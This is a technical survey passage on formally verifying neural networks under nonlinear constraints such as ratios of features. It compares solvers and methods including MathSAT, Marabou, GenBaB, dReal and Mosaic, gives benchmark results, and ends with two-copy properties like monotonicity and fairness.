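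Fractions with very long numerators and denominators can also slow the solver down. A candidate may contain such fractions, and lemmas built from them can contain even longer ones. MathSAT approximates some of these values with simpler fractions at first and uses more precise ones later. If a in the point (a, b) is such a fraction, MathSAT can place two tangent lemmas at the whole numbers on either side of a, keeping b unchanged. Both lemmas include f(x, b) = b·x, which still excludes the candidate.

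### How MathSAT compared with other solvers in 2018

Cimatti and colleagues ran MathSAT on all 11,354 problems in the standard SMT library's category for real arithmetic with products. Each solver had 1,000 seconds per problem. Most of the problems (7,006) came from runs of the theorem prover MetiTarski, so the last column of the table gives totals for the other 4,348.

| Solver | Method | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Total solved | Without MetiTarski problems |
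|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | exact algebra | 4,883 | 5,039 | 9,922 | 2,920 |
| Yices | exact algebra | 4,817 | 5,057 | 9,874 | 2,929 |
| MathSAT | incremental linearisation | 3,514 | 5,338 | 8,852 | 3,445 |
| SMT-RAT | exact algebra | 4,317 | 4,475 | 8,792 | 2,090 |
| CVC4 | incremental linearisation | 3,050 | 5,322 | 8,372 | 3,383 |
| iSAT3 | intervals | 2,404 | 4,402 | 6,806 | 2,496 |
| dReal | intervals | 0 | 4,239 | 4,239 | 2,154 |

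Z3 and Yices solved the most problems overall, but MathSAT proved more of them unsatisfiable than any other solver. A verifier needs an unsatisfiable result to prove a requirement. MathSAT was weaker on satisfiable problems, as expected of a method that finds solutions only along certain lines. CVC4, which used its own version of incremental linearisation without the line search, found 464 fewer solutions than MathSAT. The two programs differ in other ways, so the line search may not explain the whole gap.

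The methods also complemented each other. MathSAT solved 317 problems that no other solver except CVC4 did, and settled 579 whose answers the library listed as unknown. The interval-based solver dReal never gave a definite "satisfiable" answer. It returned "maybe" within its numerical tolerance 5,396 times, including on 583 unsatisfiable problems.

These results are from 2018 and are weak evidence about neural networks. The MetiTarski problems are lists of constraints joined by "and", with no cases to choose between, but a query about a ReLU network may have only a few products and hundreds of ReLUs, each with two cases.

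*Incremental Linearization*, a short overview of the method by Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, extends it to whole numbers by running the same algorithm on a linear solver for integers. This suits packet and byte counts, but arithmetic with products of integers is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every such problem.

### From products to exponentials and sigmoids

The same algorithm works for curves, including the exponentials needed when a network takes logarithms of some features and raw values of others. As with the reciprocal of a positive number, tangents bound the exponential function from below and secants bound it from above. The exact coefficients are usually irrational, so MathSAT computes them from polynomials that are guaranteed to lie on the safe side of the curve. For example, if a candidate claims that e² is 3, MathSAT can add the lemma

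eˣ > 155/21 + (331/45)(x − 2)

At x = 2 this requires a value above 7.38, and the true value is about 7.39. On 2,512 problems with exponentials and sines, MathSAT solved 1,256 and dReal 761.

In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) brought this kind of refinement to neural network verification. They wanted to prove that an image classifier gives the same answer when fog, blur or shearing alters the image. No simple formula describes such changes, so they trained a second network, the generator, to produce altered images and fed its output into the classifier. The input set is then a small region of the generator's settings, of size δ.

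The generators end in a layer of sigmoids, S-shaped functions that turn any number into a value between 0 and 1. The layer has one sigmoid for each output value, so 784 for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 3,072 for the small colour images of CIFAR-10. Earlier verifiers bounded each sigmoid once and could not tighten the bounds if the proof failed.

Wu and colleagues' method first bounds each sigmoid with one line above and one below, then passes the query to the verifier Marabou. Suppose Marabou returns a candidate counterexample in which a sigmoid has input p and output q, but its true output at p is s. The method then adds a bound made of two line segments that meet at (p, s). This is an upper bound if q is greater than s and a lower bound if q is less. Two segments are always enough to exclude the candidate, and at some points a single tangent line is enough.

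The two segments form a continuous bound that touches the curve at (p, s). The candidate lies strictly on the wrong side of this bound, so the bound removes the candidate and everything close to it. This works better than the tangent lemma for a product, which removed (3, 1.5, 4) but left its neighbours.

For each of the first 100 test images that a classifier labelled correctly, Wu and colleagues raised δ in steps of 0.02 until the proof failed or took more than 20 minutes. For two of the ten combinations of generator and classifier, the table gives the average of the largest δ that each method proved and the average time taken at that δ.

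| Method | MNIST, shear: δ | Time (s) | CIFAR-10, fog: δ | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation only | 0.104 | – | 0.219 | – |
| Branch and bound, fixed sigmoid bounds | 0.139 | 7.8 | 0.273 | 33.5 |
| Branch and bound with refinement | 0.157 | 84.1 | 0.287 | 140.8 |

Across all ten combinations, refinement raised the average δ modestly, by about 5% to 13%, over branch and bound with fixed bounds. Some of the extra time went on proving harder queries. In a separate test that started from PRIMA, a tighter approximation that bounds several neurons together, refinement increased the number of proofs on four sigmoid networks from 230 to 299. Most of that gain came from one network, where the count rose from 57 to 96 and the average time from 136 to 324 seconds.

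### What Marabou does with products

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the verifier with this refinement built in. The refinement covers only the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, another S-shaped function, although the developers write that they could extend it to other activation functions. The paper's appendix lists which parts of the program support each kind of constraint.

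| Part of Marabou 2.0 | ReLU | "Or" of linear constraints | Sigmoid, tanh | Product of two variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Bound propagation | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Complete search over cases | yes | yes | no | no |
| Linear programming | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Refinement mode | no | no | yes | no |
| Proof certificates | yes | yes | no | no |

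A user can therefore state D = I·R directly, and Marabou uses it to compute bounds. But the linear programs contain only a convex relaxation of the product, and neither the complete search nor the refinement mode removes the remaining error. Marabou can also divide the input ranges among parallel workers, which it does by default in that mode for networks with up to ten inputs. Narrower ranges should tighten the bounds on a product, as splitting the credit box did.

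The second column of the table suggests a way round the gap. Marabou's Python interface accepts an "or" of linear constraints, and the complete search handles it. A short script could run the refinement from outside:

1. Give Marabou the network, the requirement and the envelope of the ratio.
2. If the answer is "unsatisfiable", the requirement holds.
3. If Marabou returns a candidate, multiply its income by its ratio. If the result equals its debt, the counterexample is real.
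4. Otherwise, fix the candidate's income and run the query again with the ratio equation in its linear form. Do the same with the ratio fixed. A counterexample from either query is real.
5. If neither query finds one, split the piece of the box that contains the candidate, replace its envelope with an "or" of smaller envelopes, and return to step 1.

Every query in this procedure contains only linear constraints, ReLUs and disjunctions, so Marabou's complete search can handle all of them. Like MathSAT's algorithm, the procedure may never stop. It also slows down with each round, because every split adds cases.

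### Why lemmas with several cases are costly

When both factors and their product vary, refining the approximation of the product always splits the problem into cases. The envelope is the smallest convex set that contains the surface, so any linear inequality that holds for the whole surface also holds for the whole envelope and removes nothing from it. A useful new lemma must therefore apply to only part of the box, and the solver must consider each part.

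The verifier may have to repeat the search over ReLU phases (active or inactive) in each new case. If n ReLUs are unstable in the original box and remain unstable in all four quarters, the worst case grows from 2ⁿ combinations to 4·2ⁿ. In the six-ReLU example, splitting makes the search easier because the phases of four ReLUs depend only on the sign of I − 3 or R − 1.5, which is fixed within each quarter. But hidden neurons in a trained network usually mix many features, so splitting the range of one feature may leave most of them unstable.

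Repeated refinement multiplies the cases further. Three tangent points with different incomes and ratios cut the box into 16 cells. For three ratios that share no features, this gives 16³ = 4,096 combinations, each with its own search over the ReLUs. A solver that splits only when necessary will avoid most of these combinations, but there is no way to tell in advance which ones.

Wu and colleagues measured a version of this trade-off for sigmoids. Their method limits how many two-segment bounds it adds in each round. With a limit that started at 10 and grew by half each round, it solved all ten MNIST test queries. It solved eight when the limit started at 30 and seven when it started at 50, although it needed fewer rounds. On CIFAR-10, the three settings each solved nine of the ten queries, and the larger limits were faster. For the main experiments, they chose a limit that started at 30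 and doubled each round. They also tried giving every sigmoid a detailed piecewise-linear bound from the start, which was much slower than adding detail on demand.

The rounds also repeat work, because verifiers normally start each query from scratch. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) changed Marabou to record combinations of ReLU phases that the search finds impossible, called conflicts, and reuse them in later queries. If a later query narrows the allowed inputs or outputs of the same network, those combinations are still impossible, and the verifier can skip them. This made verification up to 1.9 times faster on three tasks, including searches for the largest region in which a classifier's answer stays the same.

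Adding a lemma also shrinks the set of allowed inputs, so conflicts from one round of linearisation would remain valid in the next. Elsaleh and colleagues did not test reusing conflicts between these rounds. Reuse can stop a verifier from searching the same quarter of the box twice, but a conflict that depends on the bounds of one quarter rules nothing out in the other three, so each of those may still need its own search.

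## Which other methods handle nonlinear constraints, and which give exact answers?

Envelopes and lemmas describe a ratio to a verifier that accepts only linear constraints. Other verifiers accept the ratio itself. Most of them compute linear bounds on the ratio and tighten the bounds by splitting, which is sound but never quite exact. But Mosaic, given enough time, can decide any query that combines polynomial constraints with a piecewise-linear network.

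### Computing the ratio inside the network

The credit-scoring network takes income I, debt D and their ratio R = D/I. A user can avoid a constraint linking these inputs by adding a layer in front of the network that takes only I and D, computes R, and passes on all three values. The input set is then a box again, for example with income between 2 and 4 and debt between 2 and 8. Every point in the box describes a possible applicant.

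The verifier's bounds on the division may still be too loose to prove a requirement that holds. But running the extended network once is enough to check a candidate counterexample, because it gives the true score of a possible applicant. Extending the network also avoids the problem with the competition's zero-tolerance rule for inputs, because the only input constraint left is a box.

The user can choose which features remain as inputs. If the query limits income and ratio, as in the bank's problem, keeping those two and computing debt as I·R is simpler and avoids dividing by zero. If the query also limits debt, that limit applies to a computed value, so it has to become an extra condition on the output. This is exact but may not tighten the bounds on the hidden neurons.

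This method works for any set of equations that define some features in terms of others, as long as the definitions aren't circular. For a network flow, the layer can compute bytes per second, packets per second and mean packet length from duration, bytes and packets. All the relations between the six features then hold automatically.

This method doesn't work for an inequality between two varying ratios, such as the rule that an applicant's ratio is no higher than a co-applicant's. The inequality x₁/x₂ ≤ x₃/x₄ doesn't determine any of the four features from the others, so none of them can be removed. A user could introduce a gap s ≥ 0 and compute x₁ as x₂·(x₃/x₄ − s), which builds the comparison into the network. But the limits on x₁ would then apply to this computed value, so they would become nonlinear constraints themselves.

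Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, also added a front end, but because no formula describes all the images a camera could produce. They wanted to prove that a camera network estimates a car's distance to a lane marking to within 0.25 metres. They trained a second network to turn a distance and an angle into a 16 × 16 image, then verified the two networks together over 400 small boxes of distances and angles. This reduced the input from 256 pixels to two numbers, but the proofs cover only images that the second network can produce. A ratio layer doesn't have this limitation, because the feature is defined as the division that the layer represents.

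The drawback is that the extended network is no longer piecewise linear, so the verifier needs a way to bound products and quotients.

### Splitting products and quotients: GenBaB

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* introduced GenBaB, which is now part of α,β-CROWN. GenBaB computes linear bounds for each operation from the current ranges of its inputs. If the resulting bound on the output is too loose, it chooses one of those ranges and a point at which to split it, then recomputes the bounds for each half.

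A ReLU is best split at zero, because it is linear on either side, but most other operations have no such natural point. GenBaB chooses the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower linear bounds on the two pieces. It computes these points in advance for many ranges and saves them in a table. This is done once per network and takes one or two minutes for networks with a single type of activation function and about 12 minutes for more complex ones.

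For the reciprocal, the choice of split point can greatly affect how tight the bounds are. If the lower bound on each piece is the tangent at its midpoint and the upper bound is the secant, the best place to split 1/x over a range from l to u is the geometric mean, √(l·u). For a flow lasting between a millisecond and 100 seconds, that is about 0.32 seconds. Splitting there reduces the area between the bounds from about 50,000 to about 312, while splitting at the midpoint, 50 seconds, only halves it. A table with evenly spaced entries could still be too coarse for a range this wide. Rescaling the feature or splitting it by hand would then help.

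To choose which range to split, GenBaB estimates how much each option would improve the final bound. Running bound propagation again for every option would be too slow, so it takes a shortcut:

1. During the initial run, it stores linear bounds on each neuron as functions of the network's inputs.
2. For each possible split, it recomputes the bounds only for the operations that use the split value.
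3. It substitutes the stored bounds to get from that neuron back to the inputs in a single step.

GenBaB scores values, rather than operations, to choose which one to split, because one value can feed several operations. For example, if several ratios have income as their denominator, splitting the income range tightens the bounds on all of them.

The next table shows results for networks that contain products, and the vision transformers also contain quotients. The last column counts the instances for which an attack found no counterexample, so no sound verifier could prove more than that number.

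| Network | Proved without splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | Splitting any operation | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, digits | 82 | no ReLUs | 84 | 98 |
| LSTM, colour images, 32 neurons | 16 | no ReLUs | 20 | 100 |
| LSTM, colour images, 64 neurons | 9 | no ReLUs | 14 | 100 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
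| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |
| Power-flow benchmark | 16 | 21 | 22 | 22 |

For the transformers, nearly all of the improvement came from splitting ReLUs, and also splitting the other operations added only one or two proofs. The gains on the LSTMs, which are recurrent networks without ReLUs, were also small. GenBaB helped much more on some networks with curved activation functions. On a sine network with four layers of 100 neurons, it raised the number of proofs from 4 to 60 out of 100, while an older rule for choosing splits, adapted from ReLU networks, reached only 9.

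None of these tests includes a ratio between input features. A credit model has only a few ratios, and they involve the inputs directly, so splitting them may help more than splitting the many products deep inside a transformer.

### Nonlinear formulas around a controller

Verifying neural controllers raises a similar problem, because the equations of motion for the system being controlled often contain products and quotients. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, which combines these equations and the network in one graph and splits either a neuron or the range of a state variable, such as speed.

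CLIPPER bounds a whole formula over a grid of points, then fits one linear function below it and one above, so it doesn't have to break the formula into separate products and cosines. It could bound a ratio of features in the same way. On a simple car model whose equations multiply speed by the sine and cosine of the heading, this took 12.4 seconds, compared with about 88 seconds for bounding each operation separately. However, the separate bounds gave a set of reachable states about 3.3 times smaller. Treating the formula as a whole would help little with a single ratio, but it could save time on something like the loan instalment formula.

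CLIPPER produced results for 10 of the 12 instances in a 2025 competition suite, more than any of the five tools it was compared with. It proved six of the eight specifications that hold. On the car model, CLIPPER took 79 seconds and CORA took 13, while two earlier tools that encode everything as a mixed-integer program took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds.

Another approach works backwards from the output. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) compute a box that contains every state from which a system could reach a target set. They start with the full range of states, enclose the nonlinear equations in polyhedra, and use a mixed-integer program to find the smallest and largest values each variable can take in a state that could still reach the target. The resulting box is smaller, so they can build tighter enclosures over it and repeat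 the process.

The same loop would settle the credit query from earlier sections in two rounds. The six-ReLU network satisfies y ≥ 0.8 for every real applicant, but the original envelope allows values of y as low as 0.5. Under that envelope, y can fall below 0.8 only if income is between 2.7 and 3.075 and the ratio is between 1.35 and 1.5375. Over this smaller box, a new envelope has an error of at most 0.375 × 0.1875/4, or about 0.018. Any error below 0.2 is enough to prove the requirement.

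Narrowing works well here because the possible counterexamples are all in one part of the box. If they were spread across the whole box, the smallest box containing them would be no smaller than the original.

### Taylor bounds for barrier functions

A control barrier function is a certificate that a system can stay safe. It assigns a number B(x) to each state x, and the states where B(x) is at least zero must all be safe. The controller must also always have an action that keeps the system within this region. When B is a neural network, checking the second condition involves multiplying the network's gradient by the equations of motion. Both depend on the state, so the condition contains a product of two varying quantities even if the input set is a box.

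Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, replace every part of the condition with linear bounds:

1. They divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three.
2. On each simplex, they use bound propagation to bound the network and its gradient. The gradient is itself a product of terms from successive layers, which they bound with McCormick inequalities.
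3. They replace the equations of motion with a first-order Taylor expansion, which is a linear function plus an interval that is guaranteed to contain the error.
4. They combine these bounds with further McCormick inequalities and check the resulting linear condition. If it holds, the simplex is proved. A second linear condition, built from the opposite bounds, can prove that the certificate is invalid.
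5. If neither check succeeds, they cut the simplex along its longest edge and try again on both pieces.

A Taylor expansion can be applied to any smooth formula, but the bounds can be loose. For D = I·R with income in [2, 4] and ratio in [1, 2], the expansion at the centre gives

1.5·I + 3·R − 5 ≤ D ≤ 1.5·I + 3·R − 4

These two planes are 1 apart everywhere. The McCormick envelope is also 1 wide at the centre of the box but narrows to zero at the edges, so its volume is a third as large. The lower Taylor plane is the average of the envelope's two lower planes, and the upper Taylor plane is the average of its two upper planes. Vertovec and colleagues use the same equal averages for their McCormick inequalities, although they note that tuning the weights could give tighter bounds.

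For a reciprocal, the standard error formula overestimates the linearisation error. Expanding 1/I around an income of 3 gives the line 2/3 − I/9, and the formula allows the true value to be up to 1/8 above it, although the actual gap is never more than 1/18. Smaller regions reduce both the actual gap and the overestimate, which is why the method depends so heavily on splitting.

One of the benchmarks models a drone whose turning rate includes the ratio 3(x·sin φ + y·cos φ)/(0.5 + x² + y²), where x and y give the drone's position and φ its heading. The denominator is at least 0.5, so it is never zero.

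Vertovec and colleagues verified all six of their test networks. They compared four of them with dReal, a general solver for nonlinear constraints:

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Linear bounds: time (s) | Regions examined | dReal: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.66 | 1,432 | 635 |
| 64, 64 | 5.83 | 3,554 | 1,820 |
| 64, 64 | 25.4 | 25,446 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 | 9,142 | timed out |

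The linear bounds were more than 300 times faster than dReal on the two networks that dReal could verify, running on an inexpensive graphics card that was several years old. The other two benchmarks include a control input, and one of them took 36 minutes and about three million regions. Its network had only two layers of 64 neurons, so the difficulty of the equations matters at least as much as the size of the network.

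### What dReal's answers mean

dReal solves constraints directly, including products, quotients, exponentials and the usual activation functions. Serrano and colleagues, who used it for their camera network, explain that it works with intervals. It repeatedly splits the variables' ranges into smaller boxes and discards those where the constraints cannot hold, until it reaches a chosen precision, δ.

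If no boxes are left, the constraints have no solution, and this answer is exact. If a box remains, the constraints might have a solution in it or only come close to having one. This is why dReal returned "maybe" so often in the 2018 comparison with MathSAT. Rerunning dReal with a smaller δ can help, but Serrano and colleagues point out that doing so may never settle the question.

As with incremental linearisation, the uncertainty affects requirements that hold without any margin. In the six-ReLU example, interval arithmetic can prove y ≥ 0.8 with a small enough δ. But for y ≥ 1, the interval computed for any box around the minimum extends slightly below 1, so dReal can return "maybe" however small δ is. Few requirements are that tight in practice, so for someone who wants a proof, this is a smaller problem than dReal's speed.

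### Mosaic: exact answers from a linear verifier

Teuber and colleagues designed Mosaic to verify controllers. Their main example is a network that controls a car's acceleration as it follows another car at constant speed. Its inputs are the distance p to the car in front and the relative speed v. They start from a mathematical proof that the car will never crash if it follows certain rules about when it may accelerate. The query is whether the network ever breaks these rules.

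Both sides of the query are nonlinear. The rules apply only in states where braking can still prevent a crash, which means that p ≥ v²/(2B), where B is the maximum braking rate. The rules also include the ratio of the relative speed, an input, to the acceleration, an output of the network. They nest "and" and "or" several layers deep, whereas most verifiers take a simple list of input constraints.

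Mosaic reduces this to queries that a linear verifier can handle, then checks the results exactly:

1. **Approximate.** For each nonlinear constraint, it adds a linear condition that must hold whenever the constraint holds, and another that guarantees the constraint. With B = 100, for example, a distance of at least 12.5 is enough for relative speeds from 0 to 50, and a distance of at least 50 is enough up to 100. The original constraints stay in the query, so its meaning doesn't change.
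2. **Divide the inputs.** A logic solver divides the inputs into regions that don't overlap, like the tiles of a mosaic. For each region, it collects all the forbidden outputs into a single "or".
3. **Run the linear verifier.** Mosaic leaves out the nonlinear constraints and asks a standard verifier for every possible counterexample, not just one. The verifier returns them as regions in which no ReLU changes case.
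4. **Check each region exactly.** Inside such a region, the network is a single linear function. Mosaic substitutes this function into the original constraints, which leaves a problem with only the network's inputs as unknowns. An exact solver for polynomial constraints then decides whether the region contains a real counterexample.

Dividing the inputs first avoids much repeated work. If there are seven forbidden combinations of inputs and outputs but only three different input regions, simply expanding the logic would run the verifier seven times, while Mosaic runs it three times. In one of the aircraft queries below, the logical structure allowed up to 39 trillion combinations, and Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries.

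The six-ReLU network shows why the last step matters. For y ≥ 0.8, the linear verifier finds possible counterexamples around the point (3, 1.5, 4). Where I ≥ 3, R ≥ 1.5 and D ≥ 3.5, the network computes

y = 2(I − 3) + 4(R − 1.5) + (D − 3.5)

Substituting D = I·R turns this into 2I + 4R + I·R − 15.5, which has a minimum of 1 at I = 3 and R = 1.5. The region therefore contains no real counterexample, and neither do the three other regions around that point. This also proves y ≥ 1, a requirement that holds with no margin and that both dReal and incremental linearisation can fail to prove.

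### Why Mosaic is complete

The linear approximations never exclude a real counterexample, and the regions in step 2 together cover the whole query, so any real counterexample must lie in one of the regions that the linear verifier returns. There are finitely many of these regions because a finite network has finitely many combinations of ReLU cases. Each exact check also finishes, because algorithms exist that can decide any set of polynomial constraints over the real numbers, even when the solutions are irrational, as with x·x = 2.

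This argument requires limits on all the inputs and outputs, a piecewise-linear network and polynomial constraints. Ratio equations qualify because multiplying both sides by the denominator makes them polynomial. The argument doesn't cover a network that takes logarithms of some features and raw values of others. The loan instalment formula is a borderline case. For a fixed term of 36 months, it can be written as a polynomial equation, but its degree is 38.

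Mosaic is complete, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs and doubly exponentially with the number of inputs. Giving the whole network to an exact solver would be far slower in the worst case, because the time would also be doubly exponential in the number of ReLUs.

Controllers suit this method because they often have only a few inputs, while tabular models usually have more. The LCLD credit data has 28 features, but only nine can change if the other 19 are held fixed. Those nine might be manageable if few of them appear in ratios, but Teuber and colleagues didn't test Mosaic on this kind of model.

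### Results on cruise control and aircraft

N³V, the program that implements Mosaic, uses the verifier nnenum for step 3 and the solver Z3 for exact checks. Teuber and colleagues ran it on a laptop processor to test two cruise-control networks, one with two layers of 64 ReLUs and one with four such layers, over distances from 0 to 100 and relative speeds from −200 to 200.

The larger network chose an unsafe action for about 3% of its inputs, and simulations confirmed that some of these led to crashes. Teuber and colleagues retrained it, starting some of the training runs in the regions where N³V had found counterexamples. After two rounds of retraining, N³V proved the network safe for trips of any length, except at distances below 0.08, where an emergency brake could take over.

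The table shows how the approximation in step 1 affected the time. The last column counts the regions that turned out to be spurious for the larger network before retraining.

| Approximation | Small network (s) | Large network (s) | Large network, retrained (s) | Spurious regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 228 | 277 | 5,658 |
| Coarse | 47 | 87 | 124 | 1,889 |
| Medium | 53 | 300 | 70 | 5,604 |
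| Fine | 92 | 139 | 102 | 1,306 |

Even a coarse approximation was better than none, but a more detailed one didn't always help. More detail creates more queries, and Teuber and colleagues suspect that their method of simplifying the detailed bounds sometimes made them looser. A user may have to try several settings.

General solvers could not settle the same query for either version of the larger network. dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT timed out after 12 hours, Mathematica ran out of memory, and Z3 returned "unknown". MathSAT's timeout shows that a solver using incremental linearisation can fail even when the problem has only two inputs. The difficulty probably comes from the 256 ReLUs, which general solvers handle much less efficiently than dedicated verifiers do.

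The aircraft experiments were larger. The networks advise pilots whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, with a separate network for each previous piece of advice. Each network has six layers of 45 ReLUs. Teuber and colleagues considered cases where the other aircraft flies level, and left out the advice that there is no conflict.

| Previous advice | Result | Total time (hours) | Regions with counterexamples |
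|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

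In one counterexample, the network outputs a climb advisory and then a descend advisory, which brings the two aircraft dangerously close six seconds later. Most of the running time went into finding every unsafe region. A user who only wants to know whether a network is safe could stop at the first counterexample, which took between two minutes and about an hour and a half to find.

The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact checks, because the linear approximation alone left spurious counterexamples. This is good evidence that completeness matters in practice. The two safe results hold only for level flight. When the other aircraft could climb or descend, Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for those two networks as well.

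### How the methods compare

The table covers only the tests described in this section, so the last column does not show the limit of what each method can do. The sizes are also not directly comparable, because GenBaB's image queries allow only tiny changes to one picture, while N³V's queries cover almost everything a controller could encounter.

| Method | Sound? | Complete? | Nonlinear constraints accepted | Largest case in these tests |
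|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBaB | yes | no | products, quotients and smooth functions computed inside the network | 4 layers of 500 neurons |
| CLIPPER | yes | no | equations of motion, bounded as whole formulas | system with 12 state variables |
| Taylor bounds of Vertovec and colleagues | yes | no | smooth equations multiplied by a network's gradient | 512 neurons |
| dReal | proofs are exact, solutions only within δ | only within δ | polynomials, exponentials, sines and common activation functions | 128 neurons proved, timed out at 256 |
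| Incremental linearisation in MathSAT | yes | no | polynomials, exponentials and sines | timed out at 256 ReLUs |
| Mosaic (N³V) | yes | yes, for piecewise-linear networks | polynomials on inputs and outputs, joined by "and", "or" and "not" | 270 ReLUs |

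## Why do some properties need two copies of the network, and what does the second copy cost?

The methods described so far prove statements about one input at a time, for example that no applicant in a given range scores above 2.5. Some requirements compare two inputs. Wurm notes that regulations in credit scoring and insurance pricing require that a risk score not fall when a risk factor rises. A counterexample to this requirement is a pair of applicants, so one applicant's score can't show whether a network meets it. Researchers call such requirements 2-safety properties, or two-copy properties, because the usual way to verify them is to put two copies of the network into one query.

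### Three properties over pairs of inputs

Let f be the network, A the set of allowed inputs, and x and x′ two inputs from A. Three two-copy properties come up most often.

Monotonicity in feature i means that raising this feature alone never lowers the output:

for all x, x′ in A: if x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ and x′ⱼ = xⱼ for every other feature j, then f(x′) ≥ f(x)

Global robustness means that a small change to any input causes only a small change in the output. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, define it with a tolerance ε on the inputs and a tolerance δ on the output:

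for all x, x′ in A: if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

Individual fairness means that similar people receive the same decision. Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, give each feature its own tolerance:

for all x, x′ in A: if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ δᵢ for every i, then class(x) = class(x′)

If δᵢ is zero for every attribute except gender, for example, the property requires that changing gender alone never changes the decision. Wurm's version, counterfactual fairness, replaces the protected attribute's value using a fixed rule, such as swapping 0 and 1.

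A property that requires nearby inputs to receive the same class is too strict when continuous features may vary. Any classifier that uses both of its classes has a decision boundary, and two inputs on either side of it can be arbitrarily close. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) point out that only a network that gives every input the same label could then satisfy the property. Fukuda and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing scores, while Athavale and colleagues still compare classes but ignore pairs in which the network's confidence is low.

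### Why one run is not enough

A single-run requirement amounts to a list of forbidden input-output pairs, and no such list can express monotonicity. A network that always returns 0.7 is monotone, so a list for monotonicity can't include any pair with the output 0.7. The same holds for every other output, so the list must be empty. But every network satisfies an empty list, including networks that aren't monotone. Constant networks are also robust and fair, so those properties can't be written as single-run requirements either.

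Fixing one of the two inputs gives an ordinary query. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) state monotonicity this way in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*. They compute the output for one nominal input and require every input that is at least as large in all features to have at least that output. The proof covers only comparisons with that nominal input. Proving that the network is monotone would require repeating it for every possible nominal input, and there are infinitely many. *FairQuant* (2024) similarly defines fairness both for a given individual and for the whole input domain.

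Monotonicity can also be encoded with one copy of the network, using the slope. Over a box, a ReLU network is monotone in a feature exactly when its slope in that feature is never negative, ignoring the kinks where it has no slope. *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* (2026) encodes the slope as a chain of products of weights and on-off switches, with one switch per ReLU. McCormick inequalities describe these products exactly because each switch is always at one end of its range. Even without a second copy, the resulting mixed-integer program didn't finish within 90 seconds per rule in preliminary runs with only 80 binary variables.

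### Building the product network

The two-copy method comes from program verification, where it is called self-composition. It runs a program twice on separate variables, then checks an ordinary property of the combined program. *Products of Recursive Programs for Hypersafety Verification (Extended Version)* (2025) uses the monotonicity of a division routine as an example.

Khedr and Shoukry apply the idea to networks. If a layer has weights W and constants b, the corresponding layer of the product network has

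weights [W 0; 0 W] and constants [b; b]

The zero blocks keep the copies from influencing each other. An added layer can compute |f(x) − f(x′)| with two ReLUs. The result is an ordinary ReLU network that takes the pair (x, x′) as input, so a standard verifier can handle it. A complete verifier remains complete if the constraints between the two inputs are linear.

To check whether the small network from the first section, y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂), is monotone in x₂, the query combines two copies of the network with the constraints x₁ = x₁′, x₂ ≤ x₂′ and y > y′. This query is satisfiable, because (0, −1) gives 1 and (0, 0) gives 0. The corresponding query for x₁ is unsatisfiable, because x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both increase with x₁.

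When a property requires a feature to have the same value in both copies, a single input can feed both. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) builds its first layer this way, with one set of inputs for the non-sensitive features and two for the protected ones. A model with 20 features, one of them protected, then needs 21 inputs instead of 40.

A constraint such as |x − x′| ≤ 0.1 is linear but doesn't describe a box. If a verifier accepts only boxes, the user can make x and the change d the inputs and compute x′ = x + d in an added layer. But x′ can then fall outside its limits by up to 0.1. Proofs remain valid, but Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) warn in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that a counterexample may have x′ outside those limits.

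### Counting the cases

The second copy doubles the number of variables and ReLUs. If n ReLUs are unstable in each copy, the bound on the number of phase patterns is squared, from 2ⁿ to 2²ⁿ. It grows from 64 to 4,096 for the six-ReLU network of the credit example, and from 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁶⁰⁰ for an aircraft network with 300 ReLUs.

Most of these patterns may never occur. The six ReLUs form three pairs with opposite arguments, so when no argument is zero, one copy has eight patterns and two copies have at most 64. Nearby inputs also tend to put most ReLUs in the same phase. The verifier still has to rule out the other patterns, and loose bounds can prevent it from doing so.

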